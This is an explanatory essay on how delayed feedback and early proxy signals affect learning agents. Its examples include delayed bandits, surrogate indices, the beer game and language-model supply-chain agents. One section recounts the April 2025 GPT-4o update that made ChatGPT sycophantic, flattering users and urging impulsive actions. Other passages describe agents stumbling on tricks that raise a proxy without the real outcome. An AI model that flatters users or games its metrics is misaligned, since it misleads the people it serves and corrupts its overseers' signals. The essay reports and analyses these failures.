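Most reinforcement learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. Researchers call this the Markov property, and a problem that has it a Markov decision process. An agent that treats an old state as the current one loses the property. The standard remedy is the augmented state, which combines the last observed state with every action since:

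x(t) = (s(t−Δ), a(t−Δ), …, a(t−1))

Here s is the state, a is an action and Δ is the delay. With this information, the agent can predict the present state as accurately as the delay allows, and the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best possible policy under the delay. However, the agent has many more cases to learn. If there are five possible order sizes and the delay is seven days, each stock count can occur with 5⁷ = 78,125 action histories. With a 14-day delay, there are about six billion.

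A language model can easily read an augmented state that lists seven past orders, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to experience a large share of those histories to learn what to do in each. Ryabchenko and Mou point out that any particular policy follows only one path from each observed state, so their agent chooses a whole plan when it sees the state and follows it until the next observation. Under certain assumptions about how the world works, the agent can then learn without listing the histories. It can also choose actions that make an observation more likely, much as a shop can pay someone to count the stock.

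Another solution is to estimate the current state. Some methods do this one step at a time, so each error feeds into the next estimate. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the unseen states directly from the last observed state and the actions and rewards since then. As a result, errors build up less when the delay is long.

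Delays often vary as well. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats every observation as if it had the maximum delay. If observations take between one and five steps to arrive, the agent holds each one until five steps have passed, which keeps them in order and makes the delay constant. It also learns the value of actions in terms of the original states, which avoids most of the growth in cases. On simulated robots, with a score of 0 for random behavior and 1 for a standard agent without delay, the method averaged 0.91 with a maximum delay of five steps and 0.81 with ten. The next best method scored about 0.3 lower in both cases. The rule would be very wasteful in the shop, where some orders take a month, because the agent would ignore a day-old order for that long.

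*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges histories that lead to the same current state. If deliveries are immediate, ordering 10 units and then 20 leaves the same stock as ordering 20 and then 10, so the agent can treat the two histories as one case. When nothing is random, merging leaves no more cases than there would be without the delay.

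In their tests, a simulated running robot scored about 8,600 without delay, averaged over training. With a delay of 20 steps, which is one second for this robot, an agent that learned from the full augmented state scored 111. The merging method scored 4,089, compared with 2,861 for the best earlier method. It came first on all six robots at this delay, and on four of six at delays of five and ten steps. Its advantage was less clear when the researchers added random noise to the robots' movements. With the most noise, it kept 65% to 84% of its noise-free score on five robots, while an earlier method kept 69% to 89%.

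These results are probably weak evidence of how well such an agent would run a shop. Each test lasted a million steps, and a shop making one decision a day would need more than 2,700 years to reach that number. Customers are also far less predictable than a simulated robot. The augmented state does carry over to a shop, where an agent that reads old figures should see them next to a list of everything it has done since those figures were recorded.

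### When the reward for a known action is reported late

In the remaining problem, the agent knows which action earned each reward and only has to wait for the reward to arrive. Researchers usually study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. For example, the shop's agent might choose one of five ads to run each day.

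The usual measure of performance is regret, which is what the agent would have earned by always choosing the best single option, minus what it earned. If the best ad brings 22 orders a day and the other four bring 20 each, every day on a worse ad adds 2 orders to the regret.

With stable random rewards, each ad has a fixed average, and its daily results vary randomly around it. Suppose results arrive after 30 days. For the first month the agent can only guess, and if it tries the ads equally often, it loses about 30 × 4/5 × 2 = 48 orders. After that it learns much as it would have without the delay, but a month later. The delay therefore results in about 48 lost orders whether the shop runs for one year or ten.

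Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, prove a general form of this. Leaving out constants and small logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

Σ log(T)/Δᵢ + (σ/K) Σ Δᵢ

where T is the number of rounds (the horizon), K is the number of options and Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best. The number σ is the largest count of results missing at any time. The first part is the normal cost of learning. The second comes from the delay and doesn't contain T.

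Rewards are called adversarial when the agent can't assume they have stable averages, even if nobody is working against it. They can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the agent. The regret is then about √(KT) + √D, where D is the delay summed over all rounds and rewards run from 0 to 1. If every result takes 30 days, D is about 30T, and the part of the regret due to delay is about 105 after one year and 209 after four. This part grows more slowly than the number of days, so the average regret per day due to delay falls.

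An agent usually doesn't know whether the average reward of each option will stay stable or change. The algorithm that Schlisselberg and colleagues propose starts by assuming stable averages. It keeps checking that assumption by occasionally retrying rejected options, because an ad that did badly in spring may do well in autumn, and it switches to a more cautious method if the results don't fit. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret matches the best possible in both cases.

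Similar results hold for choices on a continuous scale, such as a budget. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) splits the regret into the normal regret from learning and a drift term, which depends on how far the agent's choice moves while it waits for a result. The paper also shows that ignoring a few very late results can help. Suppose 990 of 1,000 results take one day and ten take 500. The delay term is √5,990, or about 77, if the agent uses all of them, and 10 + √990, or about 41, if it skips the ten slow ones.

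In all these models, actions don't affect later states. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, allow each action to change the state and find that the added regret still grows with the square root of the total delay. Their method also deliberately delays some of its learning by evaluating a policy from later runs while continuing to update it, but this doesn't make the regret grow any faster.

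### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that every reward arrives with a label identifying the round it belongs to. In the protocol that Schlisselberg and colleagues use, the agent receives each result with its round number. An ad platform that records the click date and the ad for each order comes close to this.

The bandit model's other assumptions fit the shop less well. In the model, each round's result arrives all at once, but a cohort's orders arrive over a month. The model's delays are also set in advance and don't depend on the agent's choices, but an ad for sofas attracts slower buyers than an ad for socks. Finally, ads in the model have no lasting effect on customers, so a voucher that moves next month's sales into this month would look like a success. A shop can meet some of these conditions by judging only complete cohorts and keeping its experiments simple.

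Dashboards that count orders by purchase date don't show which day's clicks produced the orders. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study this case, in which the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. They show that with stable random rewards, the delay can still add only a fixed amount to the regret, provided the agent knows the expected delay or an upper limit on it. If delays have no upper limit, they may add further regret that depends on how much they vary.

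When orders aren't labeled with the action that produced them, an agent should stick with each choice for longer than most orders take to arrive, because frequent switching mixes the results. Suppose ad A brings 20 orders a day and ad B brings 30, and the agent alternates them daily. Half of each day's orders come from that day's clicks, and the rest come from earlier clicks on both ads. The dashboard then shows about 22.5 orders on days with A and 27.5 on days with B, so the difference looks half as large as it is. If the agent instead runs only B for a month, all of the orders at the end of the month come from B.

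### When the world changes before the results arrive

These guarantees are less useful when the best option keeps changing, because regret compares the agent with the best fixed choice. Suppose one ad brings 30 orders a day and another brings 10, and they swap rates every 20 days. Each ad averages 20 orders a day over time, so an agent that also averages 20 has zero regret, even though always picking the better ad would bring 10 more orders a day.

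*Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (2023) uses a stricter measure that compares the agent with a sequence of changing best choices. Delay then increases the agent's shortfall by an amount that depends on how far the best choice moves between an action and the arrival of its result. The paper's algorithms require each result to be labeled with the time of its action, and the paper does not solve the case without such labels.

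If the ads swap every 20 days and results take 30, the agent learns which ad was better only after the answer has changed. It could still do well if it knew the swaps were regular, but real changes in demand rarely follow a regular schedule. Vernade, György and Mann (2020) conclude in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* that learning about the world is impossible when it changes about as fast as results arrive, because every observation is already out of date. They find that the agent can still learn if it immediately sees an intermediate signal, such as customers adding items to their carts, and if the relationship between that signal and the final result stays the same while everything else changes.

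## What happens when an early signal stands in for a late outcome

An agent that can't wait a month for order data can act on a signal it sees the same day. This signal is a proxy, an early, measurable stand-in for the late outcome that matters. Common proxies include clicks, first-week use and customer ratings.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 daily clicks lead to an item in the cart on the same day. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, or 10% of the average, compared with 22% for orders. If cart additions fall along with orders, the agent needs about four days of cart counts to detect a one-tenth drop in the purchase rate, compared with the 32 days it needed with seven-day order counts.

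The proxy therefore reduces both lag and noise, but it adds bias, because cart counts can change without a matching change in orders. Neither more data nor waiting reduces this bias, although waiting does correct yesterday's incomplete order count.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method needs two sets of data. The first is old records that contain people's early signals S, their late outcomes Y and their characteristics X from before the action. The second is a new experiment that contains S, X and who received the new action, but not Y, which lies in the future. The method has three steps:

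1. In the old records, estimate μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], the average late outcome of people with signals s and characteristics x. This function is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the people who didn't get the new action from the average of those who did.

The simplest index gives each signal a fixed weight. Suppose the shop's records show that each cart is associated with 0.15 more orders, and each return visit within three days with 0.05 more. If a new ad brings 20 more carts and 40 more return visits per 1,000 clicks, the index predicts 20 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.05 = 5 more orders per 1,000 clicks.

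This works under three conditions. The experiment must assign the action randomly, or as good as randomly among people with the same characteristics X. The action must affect the late outcome only through the measured signals, which statisticians call surrogacy, so two people with the same signals and characteristics must have the same prospects whether or not they got the new action. The signals must also predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

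The agent can't test surrogacy with these data, because neither set contains both the action and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index built on clicks from informative ads, where clicks often lead to purchases. A clickbait ad attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the index overestimates the sales it will produce. Adding time spent on the website to the index should reduce the error, and the surrogacy condition becomes more plausible with more signals.

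### How well the index has predicted late outcomes

The main test in *The Surrogate Index* uses data from a job-training program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and tried to predict it from early employment, earnings and welfare receipts, using an index fitted to data from 13,725 people at three other sites.

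With one quarter of data, the index predicted an effect of only 1.1 points. With six quarters, it predicted 6.1 points, which was close to the true figure and available seven and a half years earlier. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the program's benefit faded.

The conditions held only in part. With six quarters of signals, the researchers found no clear sign that the program affected employment other than through those signals, but the comparability condition failed their test. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The good prediction is encouraging for similar programs but doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will be good.

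Netflix has tested the surrogate index on many more decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days for 1,098 variants tested in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were also clear improvements at 63 days, and none was clearly harmful.

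However, the index found only 65% of the improvements. The 95% agreement also makes the index look better than it is, because roughly four in five variants had no clear effect at 63 days, and those are easy to agree on. The early signal was also the same metric as the late one, and the first 14 days counted toward the 63-day average. The researchers still argue for the shorter test because finding as many improvements as the 63-day test would take about 53% more experiments, and two-week tests could make room for up to four times as many experiments.

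An index can also do better than a simple proxy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index to choose which customers should receive an offer. The index's estimates of the offer's effect soon became indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of revenue. A rule trained directly on a simple proxy, the first one to six months of revenue, did not detectably beat the firm's existing practice.

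### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, an action raises a proxy that reliably predicts the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. Suppose the shop's agent tries a page that hides the shipping charge until a customer adds something to the cart. Customers can also skip the cart and buy through an express button.

| Per 1,000 clicks | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the cart | 100 | 200 |
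| Orders from them | 16 (16%) | 14 (7%) |
| People who don't | 900 | 800 |
| Orders from them | 4 (0.4%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Total orders | 20 | 16 |

On both pages, people who use the cart are far more likely to order than people who don't. The new page doubles the number of carts, so an index fitted to the old page predicts about 36 orders. The new page brings only 16, because many people fill a cart just to find out the shipping charge, and some buyers leave because they learn the charge so late.

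The first effect is confounding. Keen customers both fill carts and buy, but getting a less keen customer to fill a cart doesn't make that person keen. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden differences can bias an index even if the action affects the outcome only through the early signals. The second effect breaks surrogacy directly, because the page lowers sales in a way that the cart count doesn't capture.

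*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A higher signal must go with a better outcome, the action must not lower the signal, and people with the same signal must do at least as well with the action as without it. The new page meets the first two but fails the third, because the order rate among cart users falls from 16% to 7%. The third is also the only condition an agent can't check until the orders arrive.

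A strong correlation across people is poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) simulated a proxy that had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome across users. Choosing the message with the best proxy score still gave results 50% worse than choosing at random, because the messages that scored best on the proxy had the worst outcomes.

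One recommended alternative is to compare the average proxy score and average outcome of each past action. If actions with higher proxy scores had worse outcomes, the team should stop using the proxy. But this comparison needs many actions. In a live notification system at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local services, the correlation across five messages was −0.80. With only five messages, that estimate was too uncertain to show whether higher proxy scores went with worse outcomes.

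### How often the sign reverses in practice

Early effects seem to reverse only rarely on large platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. Most participants thought that short- and long-run effects usually have the same sign, though their size often changes. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, which is the late metric itself measured early.

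The experts said the exceptions occur in pricing, aggressive attempts to raise revenue, and the quality of content, which is worrying for an agent that runs a shop. Facebook, for example, turned off some of its penalties for clickbait and low-quality ad pages for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

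The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete, because platforms run few long experiments and usually stop a test early if its effect is very large in either direction. An agent that tries unusual actions could encounter reversals more often than these records suggest.

### Updating as partial results arrive

An agent can also start with the early signal and revise its estimate each day as more of the outcome comes in, rather than choose between that signal and the final result. Researchers working with Spotify developed such a method for podcast recommendations in *Impatient Bandits* (2023). Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) extended it in a paper with the same title and reported a live test.

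Spotify wanted to recommend shows that people would keep listening to for 60 days. Its method estimates how many listeners return to a show on each of those days and how uncertain those estimates are. It uses older shows to learn how the days are related, so if many people come back on days 2 to 5, it raises its estimates for days 6 to 60 as well. It then draws a random set of plausible values for every show and recommends the show with the best draw. Shows with uncertain estimates sometimes get a high draw, so the method keeps trying them.

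The uncertainty matters because early data can remove only part of it. Suppose the early average has a correlation of 0.8 with the 60-day average across shows. Even with unlimited early listeners, the standard deviation of the estimate falls only to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its original value. Reducing it further requires data from later days. An agent that treats the early signal as the goal ignores this limit and can settle on the wrong show.

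In simulations with data from 200 real shows, a version that used only whether people returned on day 2 never settled on the best shows. A version that waited 60 days did about as badly until the first full results arrived. The updating method performed almost as well as a version that received every result immediately. But without what it had learned from older shows, it did no better than the version that waited. A shop without a long record of similar products would have the same problem.

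The live test involved hundreds of millions of users over two months. For recently released shows, listening over the next 60 days rose by more than 50% per recommendation shown, compared with a system that waited for full results. Across all shows on the same shelf of the app, 60-day listening time rose by more than 10%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows. Spotify rolled out the change after further tests, but an agent judged only on first listens might have rejected it. The live version ranked shows by their estimated value and did not deliberately experiment, so the test supports updating the estimates more than it supports using random draws to choose shows.

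Later work examines how to collect and combine the two kinds of feedback. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) uses old records to decide whom to recruit for a new experiment and how to divide them between the options. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) studies systems that learn which language model should handle each request. A lasting bias in the proxy can distort a model trained on both proxy and real rewards, so one of the paper's two methods trains a separate model on real rewards alone and adjusts how much to rely on each model.

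### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. People at OpenAI, rather than an autonomous agent, made this release, but they relied on early signals much as an agent would.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal, and it also included changes involving newer data and the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited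 sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the shift stronger.

OpenAI then tested the new model with similar signals. The model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and none of the required evaluations measured it. Those impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

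The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating records whether someone liked an answer, not whether the advice turned out well a month later. People noticed the sycophancy within days of wide release, without waiting for late outcomes, but a subtler shift in behavior might have lasted much longer.

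OpenAI's own early assessment doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases. The testers' unease had been a better early signal than the ratings, but it wasn't quantified.

### Why repeated optimization wears out a proxy

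A proxy can predict well for years and fail soon after an agent starts to optimize it. One reason is that an agent choosing the action with the highest predicted result tends to choose one whose prediction is too high.

Suppose the true effects of different page designs have a standard deviation of 1 order a day, and the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If both are normally distributed and independent, the design with the highest predicted gain out of 10 has a predicted gain of about 3.4 orders a day and a true gain of about 0.7. With 100 designs, the predicted gain is about 5.6 and the true gain about 1.1. Testing more designs still increases the true gain a little, but the prediction overstates it by a larger amount.

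This kind of error makes gains smaller than expected, but the problem is worse when the agent finds new ways to move the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company whose past experiments show that people who are active on day 7 are often still active on day 60. The company starts sending notifications every seven days, and activity on day 7 rises. People used to come back because they liked the product, but now they come back because of a notification, so activity on day 7 may no longer predict activity on day 60.

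The shop's shipping page had the same effect on carts. An agent that tests page after page and keeps whatever raises the cart count will eventually come across such a trick, even if nobody intended it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Recalibrating against late outcomes

The usual reply is that the late outcomes eventually arrive, so the agent can use them to correct the proxy. After a month, the shop's agent would see that the new page brought 16 orders per 1,000 clicks instead of the predicted 36, and it would lower the value it gives to a cart.

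Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, show how an agent can do this by checking only some outcomes. It replaces each prediction h with

Φ = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h)

where Y is the real outcome and ρ is the probability that the agent measures it. Q is 1 if the agent does so and 0 otherwise. If the agent measures a quarter of the outcomes, each error it finds counts four times, to stand for the three it didn't look for. The average is then correct even if the proxy is badly biased, though fewer checks make it noisier.

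Their method makes most of its checks where the options being considered would lead to different actions and the early signal leaves the most doubt. They tested it on simulated data and on records from a video app. In their setting, measuring an outcome costs money but takes no time, whereas the shop's orders cost nothing to record but take up to 30 days to arrive.

Recalibration is slow for a small business. Suppose the shop shows the old page to half its visitors and the new page to the other half for 30 days. The old page brings about 300 orders and the new one 240. The difference of 60, with a standard deviation of about 23, is large enough to act on, but the last orders arrive 30 days after the test ends. The agent therefore needs two months to correct one mistake, and the shop loses about 60 orders by running the test.

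Larger companies can learn from many past experiments, but only if those experiments resemble the new one. According to Sigerson and colleagues, an index built from notification experiments could be very misleading for changes in ranking, and even one used for notifications goes out of date as the notifications change. Chance can also make a proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more active people, its early and late results will both be higher even if the action did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment in two and comparing early results from one half with late results from the other.

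An agent can also use past errors to judge how far to trust a proxy. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) compared the 95% ranges calculated from a proxy with those from the real outcome in a set of experiments with slow outcomes. The two ranges overlapped in only 68% of cases. After the researchers allowed for the proxy's errors in earlier experiments, the ranges overlapped in every case, but the proxy's ranges were more than twice as wide. With ranges that wide, an agent often couldn't yet tell whether a change had helped.

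Even a well-calibrated proxy has been checked only against actions old enough to have results. If the shop's agent changes the page every day, the latest corrections are based on the page from about 30 versions ago. They remain useful if the changes are small variations on the same idea. But if the agent keeps finding new ways to fill carts without increasing orders, each one can do harm for a month before the effect appears in the order data.

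## Why correcting on old information makes a system swing

An agent can read accurate figures and still make its results worse if the figures are old and it corrects too strongly. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, gives the example of a guest showering in an unfamiliar hotel. The water is cold, so the guest turns up the hot tap. The pipe is still full of cold water, so the shower stays cold and the guest turns the tap up again. When the temperature feels right, the guest steps in, and a second later the water is scalding. Each turn was reasonable given the water the guest could feel, but that water had left the tap some time earlier.

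### The delay equation

The shop's agent can do the same with its bids. Suppose that on day 0 the share of clicks that lead to an order falls by a sixth. The cost per order rises from $50, the agent's target, to $60. The agent can lower this cost by bidding less. Assume that a lower bid immediately makes every click cheaper and changes nothing else.

The agent looks only at the cost per order. It judges each cohort after seven days and corrects for missing orders, so every reading is right but a week old. Leaving noise aside, the gap between the cost and the target follows the equation

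g(t+1) = g(t) − k · g(t−d)

where g(t) is the gap on day t, k is the gain and d is the age of the reading in days. Tomorrow's gap is today's gap minus a fraction of the gap from d days ago.

A gain of 0.3 would be cautious with fresh readings, since the gap would shrink by 30% a day and never change sign. With a seven-day lag, it leads to disaster:

| Day | Cost per order, gain 0.04 | Gain 0.1 | Gain 0.3 |
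|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | $60.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 10 | $58.80 | $57.00 | $51.00 |
| 14 | $57.20 | $53.00 | $39.00 |
| 18 | $55.70 | $49.60 | $32.40 |
| 25 | $53.68 | $47.46 | $54.42 |
| 32 | $52.34 | $48.65 | $78.23 |
| 45 | $51.00 | $50.62 | $4.68 |

With the gain of 0.3, the agent first sees the $60 on day 7 and cuts the cost by $3. By day 11 the cost is below the target, but the agent keeps reading $60 until day 14, because those readings all date from before its first cut. By then it has made eight cuts of $3, a total of $24, to close a gap of $10. When the low costs show up in its readings, it raises the bid for just as long, and each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before. In practice the swings would stop growing at some limit, because a cost of $4.68 per order means paying about 8 cents a click, and a bid that low would win almost no clicks.

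With a gain of 0.1, the system overshoots the target by about $2.50 and then settles. With a gain of 0.04, it never overshoots, but by day 25 it has closed no more than two-thirds of the gap.

### Where the limits lie

At the border between settling and growing, the gap swings in a wave of constant size, falling fastest a quarter of a cycle after each peak. The agent cuts hardest when it reads the peak, d days after it happened. That cut takes effect over the following day, which is on average d + ½ days after the peak. The wave can continue at this size only if the gap falls fastest at that same moment, so a quarter of the cycle lasts d + ½ days and the whole cycle lasts 4d + 2 days.

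A wave of height 1 that repeats every P days changes by at most 2·sin(π/P) in a day, and the agent's largest correction is k. Setting the two equal, with P = 4d + 2, gives the stability limit:

k < 2·sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

With a one-day lag, the limit is 1 and the cycle should last six days, which is easy to check by hand. If the gap is $10 on each of the first two days, the equation with k = 1 gives gaps of 10, 10, 0, −10, −10 and 0 dollars, and then the sequence repeats.

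Approaching the target without overshooting requires a much smaller gain. Suppose each day's gap is the same fraction z of the previous day's gap. Putting this into the equation gives k = z^d·(1 − z). For z between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is largest when z = d/(d+1), where it equals d^d/(d+1)^(d+1). If k is above that value, no such z exists and the gap has to cross zero.

| Age of the reading | Swings grow if the gain is above | Length of a cycle at that limit | Overshoots if the gain is above |
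|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 2 | 2 days | 1 |
| 1 day | 1 | 6 days | 0.25 |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 30 days | 0.05 |
| 30 days | 0.05 | 122 days | 0.01 |

Someone looking at a chart of the shop's costs could easily mistake the monthly cycle at a seven-day lag for an effect of paydays.

*At Stability's Edge* (Giladi, Nacson and colleagues, 2019) derives the same stability limit for training neural networks. When many computers train one network without waiting for each other, each calculates its correction from a version of the network that the others have since changed. The researchers trained an image-recognition network until it settled, then added delays and tried different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. The highest learning rate at which the network stayed settled fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the equation predicts. They also calculated that when delays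 vary at random, the same relationship holds for the average delay.

They also found that ordinary momentum, a common training technique in which each step continues part of the previous one, lowered the limit further. An agent that expects costs to keep rising because they have been rising may have a similar problem, since it adjusts its correction for a trend that its own late corrections created.

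In the equation, d counts decisions rather than days. An agent that acts every hour on week-old readings has d = 168, so its gain must stay below 0.009 per decision. Over 24 decisions that adds up to about 0.22 a day, barely more than the limit of 0.21 for an agent that acts once a day. Acting more often therefore barely lets the agent correct faster, and if it keeps its daily gain when it moves to hourly decisions, it will swing wildly.

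Averaging also lowers the limit. If the shop's agent averages the last seven settled cohorts to reduce noise, its data is ten days old on average, and the limit falls from 0.21 to about 0.16.

### Forgetting the orders already on the way

The bidding agent mistakenly made the same correction eight times. Each morning it treated the gap as new, although the effects of its earlier cuts had not yet shown up. Researchers have studied this mistake for decades with the beer distribution game, which MIT developed around 1960 to teach management students.

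Four players run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and shipments both take time, so every player except the factory waits at least four weeks for beer, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players aren't allowed to talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

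Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reported an experiment with the game. The experiment became well known when a journal published it in 1989. Every player starts with 12 cases, and customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. Their 44 players were MIT students and business executives. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the results probably overstate how well people played.

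The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. The players first ran out of beer and then had far too much. Unfilled orders peaked at an average of 35 cases between weeks 20 and 25, and stocks peaked at 40 cases a few weeks later. Customers had raised their purchases by four cases a week, but the factory's weekly orders rose by an average of 28 at their peak. Across the games, the variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's.

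This growth in variation from each step of the supply chain to the next is called the bullwhip effect. Companies can cause it for sensible reasons, such as buying extra during a discount or ordering more than they need when a supplier is rationing. The game has no discounts or rationing. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed such reasons and told all players how customer demand was distributed, but the effect remained.

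To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α · (S′ − S − β · SL)

Here S is the player's stock minus any unfilled orders, SL is the supply line of beer ordered but not yet received, and S′ is the total the player wants. An order can't be negative. α is the gain, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with β = 1 counts every case on the way, while a player with β = 0 ignores orders already placed and keeps ordering more beer to cover the same shortage.

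The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. The average α was 0.26, so most players weren't especially aggressive. The best settings were α = 1 and β = 1, because a player who counts everything on the way can safely correct the whole gap every week. Forgetting the supply line makes orders swing even when α is modest.

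Two of the factories illustrate the difference. The player at one had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, and so ordered about two-thirds of the shortage three weeks in a row before the first of that beer arrived. The distributor's orders had risen from 4 to 20 cases, but the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The player at the other factory had an α of 0.35 and counted the whole supply line. Its distributor's orders were more erratic, reaching 50 cases, but the factory's orders varied less than the ones it received.

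Some amplification is unavoidable. When demand rises, stocks fall until new deliveries arrive, and rebuilding them requires ordering more than customers are buying for a while. In a simulated factory with an eight-week production time, Sterman found that a 20% rise in customer orders temporarily raised production starts by 42%. Output then settled without swinging because the factory's managers allowed for the goods already in production. An agent can be right to order more than current demand, but it is a mistake to continue after it has ordered enough.

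The players rarely realized that they had caused the swings themselves. After the game, Sterman asked them to draw what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed, and many were shocked to learn that purchases had gone up once and stayed there. They blamed the customers, and many thought that better forecasts would have helped. The shop's agent could make the same mistake by writing "costs unusually volatile this month" in its notes when its own bids caused the swings. In later runs, it would then look for the cause in the market and might react even more strongly.

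### When language models play the beer game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to language models and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models that don't reason step by step had roughly twice the students' costs. Without any help, newer models had lower costs than the students, by 33% for GPT-5 mini and 77% for Qwen-3 4B, a small open model. In the best setup, Qwen-3 4B had a spending limit and received selected information from across the chain, and its average costs over 30 games were 80% lower than the students'.

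The averages hide large differences between games. Customers bought exactly the same amounts each time, and the instructions didn't change either:

| Model, without help | Average cost | Cost of the worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

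Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences the "agent bullwhip." The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing how much two players' orders vary from week to week within one game. The agent bullwhip is measured by comparing many runs of the same game with identical demand. Let Var(k, t) be the variance, across runs, of the order that player k places in week t. An agent bullwhip occurs if Var(k, t) is greater than Var(k−1, t), so runs differ more at each step up the chain, or if Var(k, t+1) is greater than Var(k, t), so they differ more as time passes.

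With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot, and increasingly so in later weeks. This happened even when customers bought four cases every week, which left the agents only their own and each other's orders to react to. A language model's answers contain some randomness, so one run may begin with a slightly larger order than another. That order changes later stocks, shortages and deliveries, and the agents react to those changes.

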